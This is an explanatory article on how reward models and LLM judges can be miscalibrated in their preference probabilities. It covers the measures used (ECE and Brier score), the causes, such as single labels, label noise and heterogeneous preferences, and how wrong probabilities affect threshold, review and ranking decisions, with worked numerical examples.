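# Miscalibrated preference predictions: their effects on decisions and how to correct them

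## What does it mean for a preference prediction to be calibrated?

A preference model predicts which of two or more options people will prefer, and with what probability. The options may be two chatbot answers, a page of search results or a set of advertisements. The model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people choose each option. For example, when it gives options an 80% chance of being preferred, people choose those options 80% of the time. A miscalibrated model may still usually predict the preferred option correctly, but anyone who bases decisions on its probabilities is relying on wrong numbers.

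Reward models and LLM judges are the preference models that matter most for language models. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer one score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes its two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human comparisons of answers, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model towards answers with high scores. In best-of-n, they leave the language model unchanged, draw n answers to the same prompt and keep the one that scores highest. An LLM judge needs no separate training. It is a language model prompted with instructions, a question and the answers to compare or grade. Developers use LLM judges to evaluate chatbots and to produce preference data in place of human annotators. Search engines, recommender systems and advertising platforms also rank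 items by similar predictions.

### From scores to probabilities

A score is not yet a probability. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 that depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 1.0. The gap is 1.0, so the model predicts that A wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.0)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

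Lambert explains that, for each human comparison, the reward model is trained with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the answer the person chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Confident mistakes therefore get a much larger penalty than hesitant ones. This pushes the model towards accurate probabilities on the comparisons it trains on, but doesn't guarantee that they will be accurate on new ones.

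With more than two answers the Plackett–Luce model takes over. It treats exp(r) as the strength of an answer, and the probability that an answer is the best of its set (the top-1 probability) is its share of the total strength:

P(A is best of A, B, C, D) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C) + exp(r_D))

Take scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The strengths are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48, and the top-1 probabilities are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. For a whole ranking, the rule fills first place, then applies again to the answers that remain, and so on down. With only two answers it reduces to Bradley–Terry. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, used top-1 probabilities to test reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that offers four candidate answers to each prompt. (Their appendix has the raw scores in the formula where the exponentials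 stand here. That version holds only for strengths, which are always positive, whereas a reward model's scores can be negative.)

### Measuring the gap between prediction and outcome

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so no single comparison can show that a prediction of 73% was wrong. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper on image classifiers, explains that the predicted outcome should occur in 30% of the cases to which a model gives a probability of 0.3.

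The probabilities matter because people disagree. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites earlier reports of 76% human agreement with the collected preferences for summaries, and 73% agreement between annotators for answers to general instructions. If one person in four would choose differently, a prediction of 99% is too high, even if most people do prefer the predicted answer. A model is overconfident when its predicted probabilities lie further from 50% than the observed frequencies, for example when it predicts 90% where the true frequency is 75%, or 10% where it is 25%. It is underconfident when its predictions lie closer to 50% than the observed frequencies, for example when it predicts 60% where people choose that answer 75% of the time.

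In each of the ten pairs below, A is the answer with the higher score. Model 2 is a copy of Model 1 with every score doubled, so both models order every pair the same way.

| Comparisons | Score gap, Model 1 | P(A beats B), Model 1 | Score gap, Model 2 | P(A beats B), Model 2 | People preferred A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.41 | 60% | 0.81 | 69% | 3 of 5 |
| 6 to 10 | 1.39 | 80% | 2.77 | 94% | 4 of 5 |

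Both models pick the winner in seven pairs out of ten, so their accuracy is 70%. Model 1 is perfectly calibrated on these pairs. Model 2 is overconfident in both rows.

The most common summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE). The method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) sorts the predictions into bins of equal width, takes the difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Model 1 has an ECE of zero. Model 2 has gaps of 0.092 and 0.141, and each bin holds half of the comparisons, so its ECE is 0.117. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average prediction on the horizontal axis and its observed frequency on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated predictions fall on the diagonal, and Model 2's two points lie below it.

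The Brier score, which doesn't require bins, is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. For Model 1, each of the three wins in the first row adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and each of the two losses adds 0.6² = 0.36. In the second row, each of the four wins adds 0.04, and the loss adds 0.64. The total is 2.00 over ten comparisons, so Model 1's Brier score is 0.200. Model 2's is 0.214.

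Ten comparisons are far too few for a real test. Even with 100 comparisons in a bin at 80%, chance alone typically moves the observed frequency by about four percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model will show some ECE on any finite test set, and its ECE also depends on how the analyst chooses the bins.

Accuracy is an unreliable guide to calibration in trained models too. Shen and colleagues trained reward models after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in 30% of the training pairs. With UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the models kept between 93% and 95% of their peak accuracy, depending on the base model, while the ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The noise improved calibration by this measure because it pulled the predicted probabilities towards 50%, and the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident. Across different reward models, Thies and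 colleagues found a strong but imperfect correlation between top-1 calibration and benchmark accuracy.

### Why the order of the pairs matters

Preference datasets usually store each comparison as a prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, in that order. Computing ECE on the predicted probability that the first answer wins is then a mistake, because the first answer always wins and every prediction is compared with 100%.

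When the preferred answer is always listed first in the ten comparisons, Model 1 assigns it 60% three times, 40% twice, 80% four times and 20% once. The average distance from 100% is 0.40, so Model 1 gets an ECE of 0.40 even though it is perfectly calibrated. Model 2 is overconfident but looks better, with an ECE of 0.35. If its scores were multiplied further, its ECE would fall towards 0.30, the share of pairs it orders wrongly. Shen and colleagues show that, in general, an ECE computed on preferred-first data can reach zero only for a perfect predictor whose probabilities are all 0 or 1.

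They symmetrise the data by including each pair twice, once in its original order with the label 1 and once flipped with the label 0. Model 1 now has ten predictions for the original order and ten for the reverse. Of the reversed predictions, two in five of those at 40% come true and one in five of those at 20%, so its ECE returns to zero. Model 2's ECE returns to 0.117. An older method takes the larger of the two probabilities as the model's confidence and counts how often the favoured answer won. It yields the same ECE, but its reliability diagram covers only the half from 50% to 100%. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, uses flipped pairs with opposite labels as well. A reward model's ECE deserves some suspicion if it is reported without saying how the pairs were ordered.

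On symmetrised data, even a useless model that predicts 50% for every pair has a perfect ECE of zero, since each answer wins in one of its two rows. Its Brier score is 0.25, worse than Model 2's 0.214, because the Brier score also rewards a model for telling likely winners from unlikely ones. A poor Brier score therefore does not prove miscalibration. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) argues of such scores in general that a model can be far from the true probabilities by its average score and still be calibrated.

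It therefore makes sense to report both ECE and the Brier score. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reports both for five ways of estimating uncertainty in reward models, using simulated preferences in a simulated walking task. The paper's own method had the lowest ECE but came second on the Brier score, behind an ensemble of separately trained models.

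### Shifted scores and stretched scores

A reward model's scores can be wrong in two ways that leave the order of the answers untouched, and they do different damage.

Adding the same constant to every score, called a shift, does not change the predicted preferences. If A and B move from 2.0 and 1.0 to 7.0 and 6.0, the gap is still 1.0 and the prediction is still 73%. Top-1 probabilities do not change either. Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the constant could differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the training penalty. Comparison data alone therefore cannot determine where zero lies. Some training recipes set the zero point by convention. For example, the ensembles in *RewardUQ* have an extra penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in a pair, which keeps scores centred near zero, but a score of 3 still does not indicate a particular level of quality. A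 developer who wants to reject every answer below 3, or to compare scores across prompts, needs scale calibration, which makes an item's own score meaningful in absolute terms, for example as the probability of a click.

A stretch multiplies every score by a positive constant, as in Model 2. Doubling the scores of A and B raises the prediction from 73% to 88%, and halving them lowers it to 62%. In the example with four answers, doubling raises the top-1 probability of A from 64% to 86%. Zhou and Biyik include the multiplier in the Bradley–Terry formula as a separate number that represents how consistently an annotator picks the better option. An annotator with a high value nearly always picks it, while one with a value near zero chooses almost at random. If the multiplier implied by a model's scores is too high for the people whose preferences it predicts, the model is overconfident. Temperature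 scaling, which divides all scores by one fitted number, can undo a stretch but cannot determine where zero should be.

LLM judges can be better at ranking answers than at giving them accurate absolute scores. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed 480 answers that a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, had graded from 0 to 1, using grades from the stronger GPT-5 as the reference. The small model gave 61% of the answers exactly 0.85, and its grades had a correlation of only 0.39 with the reference. But when Sood compared the answers in pairs, the answer that the small model graded higher was also the one GPT-5 favoured in 73.6% of the pairs where the small model's two grades differed.

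He also fitted a Bradley–Terry curve to the differences between grades. With its slope of 4.26, a lead of 0.10 corresponds to a win probability of about 60%, which is much easier to use than a pair of grades such as 0.85 and 0.75. The curve's Brier score was 0.223, modestly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

The evidence is limited because the reference is itself a language model and the pairs reuse the same 480 answers many times. In a cleaner test on 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt, the judge gave equal grades in 47% of cases. It was right in 22 of the remaining 26, but 18 of those 26 involved a system labelled "unhelpful", whose answers it always ranked lower. It got four of the other eight, closer pairs right. Sood's data support using this judge to tell good answers from bad ones, but they are too limited to support any conclusion about close calls.

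The word "calibration" has other uses in this literature. In work on recommender systems, it can mean that recommendations match a user's mix of interests, so that someone who watches mostly drama and some comedy gets both in about that proportion. In research on chatbots, it often means that a chatbot's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 90% certainty are correct 90% of the time. Some authors also use the word for removing a bias from a reward model's scores, such as higher scores for longer answers. This correction can change which answer scores highest.

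## How miscalibrated are preference models, and why?

Published measurements range from almost no error to a gap of more than 20 percentage points between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. They don't yield a typical figure because researchers tested different models on different answers and used different standards for the right choice. A model can also be well calibrated on one set of comparisons and badly calibrated on another.

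### Reward models

In an early test, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found good calibration in reward models from the AI company Anthropic. The models were trained on conversations between crowdworkers and Anthropic's chatbots. At each turn, the crowdworker saw two answers and picked the more helpful one or, in conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The researchers measured how often the higher-scoring answer had won in held-out pairs and compared this with the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts for that score gap.

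Models trained and tested on helpfulness data alone followed the predicted curve very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning they ordered pairs correctly a little more often than their probabilities implied. These results cover one company's models in 2022, the largest with 52 billion parameters, on the kind of data they had trained on. Bai and colleagues trusted the probabilities only for such data and within the range of scores they had tested.

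The 2026 study by Thies and colleagues covers many more models. They tested the reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard that were trained with the Bradley–Terry rule. They used the benchmark's prompts on factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety and focus (whether an answer addresses the question). Each of these prompts has four answers, only one of which is correct. The study left out the "Ties" category, where several answers can be correct. To compute the ECE, they pooled the top-1 probabilities of all the answers and sorted them into ten bins of equal width.

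The correlation between calibration and accuracy was strongest for the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, it was strongest for focus and safety and weakest for maths and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that confidence can reflect how safe or on topic an answer is because these are matters of degree, whereas one small slip makes a mathematical answer wrong.

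Part of the correlation may be arithmetic. Suppose a model always gives its top answer 100% and the other three 0%. If it is right on 80% of prompts, the top answer's probability is 20 points too high and the others are on average 6.7 points too low. The pooled ECE is 0.10, half the error rate. At 90% accuracy it falls to 0.05, although the model still gives its top answer 100% every time. So among very confident models, a lower ECE can simply reflect fewer mistakes. The same arithmetic makes a pooled ECE over four answers lower than an ECE over pairs, where a model that is just as confident and 80% accurate would get 0.20.

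The appendix formula also casts doubt on the calculation because it uses raw scores. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 would give "probabilities" of 100%, 50%, 0% and −50%. Thies and colleagues describe exponentiating the outputs first for the Plackett–Luce models they trained themselves, and they probably did the same with the reward models. The paper doesn't make clear whether they did, and the ECE values mean little if they didn't.

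Even with the right formula, the benchmark has only one correct answer per prompt. It can show whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time, but not whether 80% of people would agree with the model. Measuring agreement takes several votes on the same answers.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge can also supply a probability. In *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, Fathullah and Gales (2025) asked language models which of two summaries was better and read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next word. Their data came from SummEval, which contains 100 articles, 16 machine-written summaries of each, and human ratings of the summaries' coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

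With Flan-T5, an open model with 3 billion parameters, the ECE was 0.038 for consistency, 0.098 for coherence, 0.099 for fluency and 0.119 for relevance. Some of this error came from the order of the summaries. A judge biased towards the first summary might give a summary an 85% chance of being better when it comes first and 55% when it comes second. Averaging the two gives 70% and cancels the bias. When Fathullah and Gales averaged over both orders, the four errors fell to between 0.018 and 0.062.

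The newer Qwen2.5 models ranked the summaries more accurately than Flan-T5, but on coherence they were more overconfident and had a much higher expected calibration error (ECE).

Since then, companies have begun to offer judges built to output probabilities. These typed decision models are mostly language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight of them in October 2026 on two sets of paired answers. The alignment set has 439 questions from public preference datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The fact-related set has 533 maths and science questions. For each, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers that reach the correct result, one deliberately less clear and coherent.

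| Judge | Alignment set: accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Fact-related set: accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 78% | 0.08 | 0.17 | 100% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Kev 4B | 65% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 99% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Tev1 4B | 66% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 99% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Solar Decide | 67% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 96% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| D1 | 75% | 0.07 | 0.18 | 99% | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Perplexity Decider | 75% | 0.07 | 0.18 | 99% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
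| Clef | 75% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 99% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Clef Flash | 65% | 0.21 | 0.27 | 92% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Solar Decide had the largest calibration error on the alignment set. It was 90% confident on average but right in only 67% of cases. Its Brier score of 0.28 and Clef Flash's 0.27 are both worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50%. On the fact-related set, however, Solar Decide had an ECE of only 0.03.

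Kev 4B, by contrast, was underconfident on the fact-related set. It was right 99% of the time but had an ECE of 0.20. An ECE alone does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but with so few mistakes, overconfidence can account for at most about 0.01 of the 0.20, so nearly all of it must be underconfidence.

Clef and Perplexity Decider are the most useful models to compare because both build on the language model Qwen3.8-27B and both reached 75% accuracy on the alignment set. Clef's ECE there was 0.18, while Perplexity Decider's was 0.07. The difference must come from how the two companies adapted the model, but outsiders cannot tell which part of the adaptation caused it because neither company has published its training data.

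Lukassen and colleagues measured calibration against the datasets' existing labels rather than new human votes. They warn that some rejected answers in the alignment set may be as good as the preferred ones. Wrong test labels make a well-calibrated judge look overconfident. If a judge is 90% confident and truly right 90% of the time, but one test label in ten is wrong, its measured accuracy is 82%, so it appears overconfident by eight points. This could explain a modest error on the alignment set, but hardly an ECE of 0.25, given that other judges got 0.07 on the same labels.

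### One label per pair

Much of the overconfidence in reward models probably starts with the training data. Most preference datasets record one choice per pair. Suppose three people in four would prefer A to B, and the only annotator chose A. The training penalty for this pair is 0.31 if the model scores A 1 point above B, 0.05 at 3 points and 0.002 at 6 points. Because the penalty keeps falling as the gap grows, training on this label alone pushes the predicted probability that a person prefers A past 75% and toward 100%.

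Four labels on the same pair would penalize an overconfident prediction. If three annotators chose A and one chose B, the average penalty is 0.56 when A's score is 1.10 higher than B's, which corresponds to a 75% predicted probability that an annotator prefers A. If the gap grows to 3, the average penalty rises to 0.80 because the one vote for B adds a much larger penalty.

The same thing happens across a whole dataset if the training pairs are separable, meaning that the model can score every chosen answer above its rejected partner. Once it does, scaling up all the scores lowers the penalty on every training pair, so training pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. The model still makes mistakes on new pairs, with far too much confidence.

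Not every model trained on single labels becomes badly miscalibrated. A model that cannot memorise individual pairs has to treat similar pairs alike, so their labels work like several votes on one pair. The pull towards larger gaps also weakens as the gaps grow, so short training limits the miscalibration. Bai and colleagues typically went through their data only once, which may be one reason their models were so well calibrated, but they did not compare this with longer training. The argument follows from the mathematics of the penalty, and how much of any measured ECE it explains is an open question.

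### Noise in the labels

Wrong labels have the opposite effect, which may explain why the ECE fell when Shen and colleagues swapped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback. If a share p of people prefer A, randomly swapping 30% of the labels leaves A as the chosen answer in a share 0.3 + 0.4p of them. That share is 68% if 95% of people prefer A, and only 70% even if everyone does, so widening the score gap beyond 0.85 raises the expected penalty.

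A model that learned these noisy labels perfectly would be underconfident about real preferences. Swapping labels therefore doesn't fix miscalibration in general, and it would make calibration worse for a model that starts out well calibrated.

In their 2024 experiment, Shen and colleagues used RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, rather than held-out UltraFeedback pairs to compute the ECE of a reward model built on Llama2-7B-chat. The starting ECE of 0.183 may therefore reflect unfamiliar test questions as well as training that pushed the scores too far apart.

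Shen and colleagues also found that swapping labels pulled the predictions towards 50% faster with Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and with votes from the public chatbot comparison site LMSYS than with the other two datasets. They take this as a sign that Anthropic's labels may have been noisier to begin with. However, real annotators disagree most about close pairs, while artificial swapping affects obvious and close pairs equally often.

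### One score for people who disagree

More labels solve the problem of relying on a single vote, but a reward model still gives each answer one score, and one scale may not represent the preferences of people who value different things.

A prompt might have three answers, where A is short, B is a slightly worse version of A that is also short, and C is long. Suppose 95% of people prefer A to B. People disagree more about length, so 60% prefer either short answer to C, and 40% prefer C to both. Because A and B do equally well against C, the Bradley–Terry model would have to give them the same score to match those preferences, but it would then predict 50% for A against B instead of 95%.

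If the training data contain unlimited votes, with equally many for each pair, the scores with the lowest penalty give the following compromise:

| Pair | People who prefer the first answer | Best Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 95% | 79% |
| A against C | 60% | 76% |
| B against C | 60% | 44% |

The model is underconfident about the first pair and overconfident about the second. In the third, it favours the answer that most people reject. More data of this kind would not help, because the errors come from using a single score.

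Averages can hide miscalibration. Thies and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecast that gives a 30% chance of rain on two equally common kinds of days. If it rains on 20% of the first kind and 40% of the second, the forecast looks calibrated overall but is wrong for both. Similarly, if 95% of one group and 45% of an equally large second group prefer an answer, a reward model that predicts 70% is right for the population as a whole but off by 25 percentage points for each group.

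### New prompts and new answers

Calibration on familiar data is a poor guide to calibration on unfamiliar data. Bai and colleagues tested their models on comparisons written to probe helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The largest model picked the better answer 86% of the time, but in three cases it was confidently wrong. Each time, the better answer admitted ignorance, and the worse one was thorough, well written and misleading. This may have happened because people wrote the answers, while the reward models had trained only on text from chatbots.

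Training a language model on the scores also creates a shift, because the language model learns to write answers that score higher than those the reward model trained on. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained language models to score highly on one reward model and used the other as a check. At first the two gave similar scores. After about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which means it predicted that people would favour the trained language model more often. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

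The shift can be stronger for one goal than for another. In a related run, the language model's answers to harmful requests scored at the very top of the preference data's harmlessness range, where the reward model had few training examples. Its helpfulness scores stayed well within the range that the training examples covered well.

The split-data experiment shows that at least one of the two reward models was wrong about the later answers, but not how wrong, because nobody voted on those answers. Both halves of the data also came from the same crowdworkers and chatbots, so any mistake the two models shared would have gone unnoticed.

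## Which decisions change when the probabilities are wrong?

Miscalibration in a preference model can harm only decisions that use the values of its probabilities. If a decision uses only the order of the scores, a badly overconfident model works as well as a calibrated one that gives the same order. Decisions that compare a probability with a threshold, weigh it against a possible loss or add it to other probabilities can go wrong even when the model ranks every pair correctly.

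### Decisions that need only the order

In best-of-n, doubling every score changes the top-1 probabilities but not the answer the developer keeps. *Intra Order-preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (2020) defines an order-preserving function as one that keeps every tie and inequality among a set of scores. Such functions, the simplest of which is temperature scaling, cannot change the top answer, the top two or the top three.

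Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, conclude from this that a reward model only has to put answers in the same order as the true reward would, and doesn't need accurate probabilities. As an alternative to the Bradley–Terry model, they propose an ordinary classifier that learns to predict whether an answer won its comparison. Their claim holds for picking among sampled answers and for contextual bandits, where a system chooses one action in each situation and receives a reward. It does not hold for training with a KL penalty, because such training weighs the score against the penalty, so the result depends on how large the score gaps are.

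A correction that keeps the order of scores within each prompt can still change their order across prompts, because it can stretch the scores for one prompt and squeeze them for another. Suppose a reviewer has time to check only one of two verdicts by an LLM judge. The judge is 90% confident about a maths question and 92% confident about a poem, so the reviewer checks the maths. If verdicts like the maths one are right 98% of the time and verdicts like the poem one are right 80% of the time, the reviewer should have checked the poem. If the same increasing function had distorted both confidences, their order would have stayed the same and the reviewer would have chosen correctly.

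Adding probabilities up is riskier still, because multiplying every score gap by the same factor can reverse the result. Suppose two chatbots answer three prompts, and people prefer the first chatbot's answer 90% of the time on one prompt and 35% of the time on each of the other two. The first chatbot is ahead, with 0.90 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 1.60 expected wins out of three. A model that doubles all the score gaps predicts 99%, 22% and 22%, or about 1.44 wins, which puts the second chatbot ahead even though the model still favours the answer most people prefer on every prompt. Advertising auctions that multiply a predicted click rate by a bid also depend on the size of the prediction.

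### The threshold rule

An LLM judge has picked the better of two answers, and a developer can either accept the verdict or pay a person to review it. A wrong verdict costs 1 if the developer accepts it. A review costs 0.15 and always finds the right answer. If the verdict has a probability p of being right, the expected costs are:

cost of accepting = 1 − p

cost of reviewing = 0.15

Accepting costs no more than a review when 1 − p ≤ 0.15, so p must be at least 0.85. For other costs, the threshold for p is 1 − (cost of a review / cost of a wrong verdict). If the reviewer gets 5% of cases wrong, the expected cost of a review rises to 0.20 and the threshold drops to 0.80.

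A decision threshold can be far from 50%. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting wet without one. This person should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%.

Suppose the judge gives its verdicts a 90% chance of being right, but only 75% of them are. The developer accepts them, which actually costs 0.25 per verdict on average, 0.10 more than the 0.15 a review would have cost. The table compares this case with others under the same costs.

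| Predicted probability | True probability | Gap | Developer's choice | Cheaper choice | Loss per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | accept | review | 0.10 |
| 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.15 | accept | review | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | review | accept | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.13 | accept | accept | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | review | review | 0 |

The loss never exceeds the gap between the prediction and the true probability, q. If both lie on the same side of the 0.85 threshold, the developer makes the right choice and loses nothing, however large the gap. If they lie on opposite sides, the developer makes the wrong choice and loses the difference between 1 − q and 0.15, which equals the distance from q to the threshold. Because the threshold lies between q and the prediction, that distance cannot be greater than the gap. If a wrong verdict costs $20 instead of 1 and a review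 costs $3, a gap of 0.15 loses at most 0.15 × $20 = $3 per item.

Miscalibration that doesn't change a decision can still make a developer misjudge how many errors to expect. In the fourth row, the developer is right to accept the verdicts but expects one in a hundred to be wrong, when 14 in a hundred are. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) want predictions to meet two conditions. Acting on the predictions should be at least as good as following a rule designed for different losses, and the expected loss that a user calculates in advance should match the actual average loss. The researchers note that the second condition matters most when outcomes arrive late or never, as when a hospital cannot follow up on all its patients. Developers who accept a judge's verdicts without review are in a similar position.

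### From one gap to a whole model

Averaged over all items, the loss in the accept-or-review case can be no larger than the model's ECE, provided the ECE treats each predicted value separately instead of pooling different values in a bin. How far below that ceiling the loss falls depends on where the predictions lie. All three of the following judges have an ECE of 0.10:

| Judge's predictions | True frequencies | Average loss per item |
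|---|---|---|
| all 0.99 | 0.89 | 0 |
| all 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| spread evenly from 0.60 to 1.00 | each 0.10 lower | 0.0125 |

With the third judge, the developer makes the wrong decision only when the prediction is between 0.85 and 0.95. A quarter of the items fall in that range, and the average loss on them is 0.05.

Gopalan and Hu prove in their survey that the average loss is at most twice the ECE for any decision whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. This limit is double the one for the review decision, where reviewing has a loss of 0.15 whether or not the verdict is right, so only the other option's loss depends on the outcome. When both losses depend on the outcome, an error in the probability affects the estimates of both. For example, suppose a model gives answer A a 49% chance of beating B, so the developer shows B, but 60% of people would have preferred A. The developer satisfies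 40% of people instead of 60%, a loss of 0.20 from a probability error of 0.11.

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, argue that ECE is the wrong measure for decisions because it often overstates the loss. In their example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on days when it rains 20% of the time and a 60% chance on days when it rains 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.20, but someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is 50% or higher loses nothing from the miscalibration. Someone who takes one only at 70% or higher does lose, because they leave it at home on days when the true chance of rain is 80%.

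They propose the Calibration Decision Loss instead, which is the most that any decision-maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain if the forecaster replaced each prediction with the frequency observed for it. This worst-case loss lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE, so an ECE of 0.10 could mean a worst-case loss anywhere from 0.01 to 0.20. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) likewise describes ECE as only a loose upper bound on the loss. A developer who knows the payoffs of a particular decision can calculate the loss for that decision directly, which is better than relying on either measure.

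A good Brier score gives no comparable protection. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, construct a forecaster who predicts only 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, for events that happen half the time. Its Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from predicting 50% every time. Suppose a bettor must back "yes" or "no" in each round. Backing "yes" wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and backing "no" wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. A bettor who trusts the constant 50% always backs "yes" and earns 0.40 per round on average. One who trusts the 0% and 100% forecasts earns only 0.30, because one in five "no" bets is wrong and loses 0.9. If the forecaster replaced 0% and 100% with the true frequencies of 20% and 80%, the bettor would always back "yes" and earn 0.40 again.

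Kleinberg and colleagues define the U-calibration error of a set of forecasts as the most that any decision-maker with bounded payoffs could lose by following them instead of the constant base rate. Low calibration error guarantees low U-calibration error, but not vice versa. Hu and Wu give the example of events that never happen when the forecast is 25% and always happen when it is 75%. Everyone does at least as well with these forecasts as with a constant 50%, so the U-calibration error is zero. Under the review costs above, however, a developer would check each case predicted at 75%, at a cost of 0.15, although the event is certain. U-calibration therefore tests whether using a model is safer than ignoring it, but it can miss losses that recalibration would avoid.

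### What calibration guarantees

For a perfectly calibrated model, the threshold rule is safe. The average loss that the developer calculates from a prediction equals the true average over all the verdicts that share that prediction, so the action with the lowest calculated loss also has the lowest true average loss. Gopalan and Hu prove that, for every set of actions and payoffs, no rule that uses only the prediction does better than taking it at face value. They also prove the converse, that a model is perfectly calibrated if taking its predictions at face value is the best rule for every possible decision.

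The result can also be stated in terms of swap regret. A developer has swap regret if they would have done better by replacing every instance of one action with another, for example by reviewing all the verdicts they accepted. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) states that a model is calibrated if and only if nobody who trusts it has swap regret, whatever decision they face. Hu and Wu credit this observation to a 1999 paper by Foster and Vohra.

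Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the next event. The forecaster predicts a sequence of yes-or-no events against an opponent who knows the forecaster's method and picks each outcome. If the forecasts are deterministic, the opponent can make the event happen whenever the forecast is 50% or lower and prevent it otherwise, which keeps the ECE at 0.5 or above. But a forecaster who chooses each forecast partly at random, using only past forecasts and outcomes, can push the expected ECE towards zero over time.

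A calibrated model can be useless. If a judge is right 90% of the time, attaching 90% to every verdict is calibrated but does not help a developer choose which verdicts to check. Calibration makes it safe to act on the information in the predictions, but they may contain very little.

With more than two options, the guarantee also depends on which probabilities are calibrated. Zhao and colleagues study a user who can name an answer or reply "I don't know". A wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and "I don't know" carries a fixed smaller loss, so the choice is equivalent to the accept-or-review decision. They prove that this user needs only confidence calibration, meaning the probability of the model's top choice matches how often that choice is right.

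Other decisions also depend on the probabilities of the lower-ranked answers. Suppose a model gives four answers top-1 probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and the true figures are 60%, 10%, 20% and 10%. The top probability is correct, but a developer who shows users the first two answers would expect them to include the favourite 85% of the time, and they actually include it only 70%.

Calibrating the full set of probabilities would solve this, but the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of options. Zhao and colleagues instead use decision calibration, which calibrates predictions for all decisions with a limited number of actions and takes far less data. In image classification tests on skin-lesion photographs and ImageNet, their method led to better decisions than existing recalibration methods, though the gain for preference predictions could be larger or smaller. However,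 *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) finds decision calibration computationally inefficient.

### Right on average, wrong in every category

Suppose a judge is 90% confident in every verdict. Half of its verdicts concern coding, where it is right 98% of the time, and half concern creative writing, where it is right 82% of the time. The errors cancel out, so the ECE is zero.

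With a threshold of 0.85, the developer accepts every verdict at an average cost of 0.10. Someone who knew the two rates would accept the coding verdicts at a cost of 0.02 each and review the creative-writing verdicts at 0.15 each, for an average of 0.085. Not knowing the rates therefore adds 0.03 to the cost of each creative-writing verdict. If reviews cost 0.05 instead, the threshold would be 0.95 and the developer would review everything. This would waste 0.03 on each coding verdict, because accepting it would cost only 0.02. The costs determine which category is handled wrongly, so nobody can identify it from the predictions alone.

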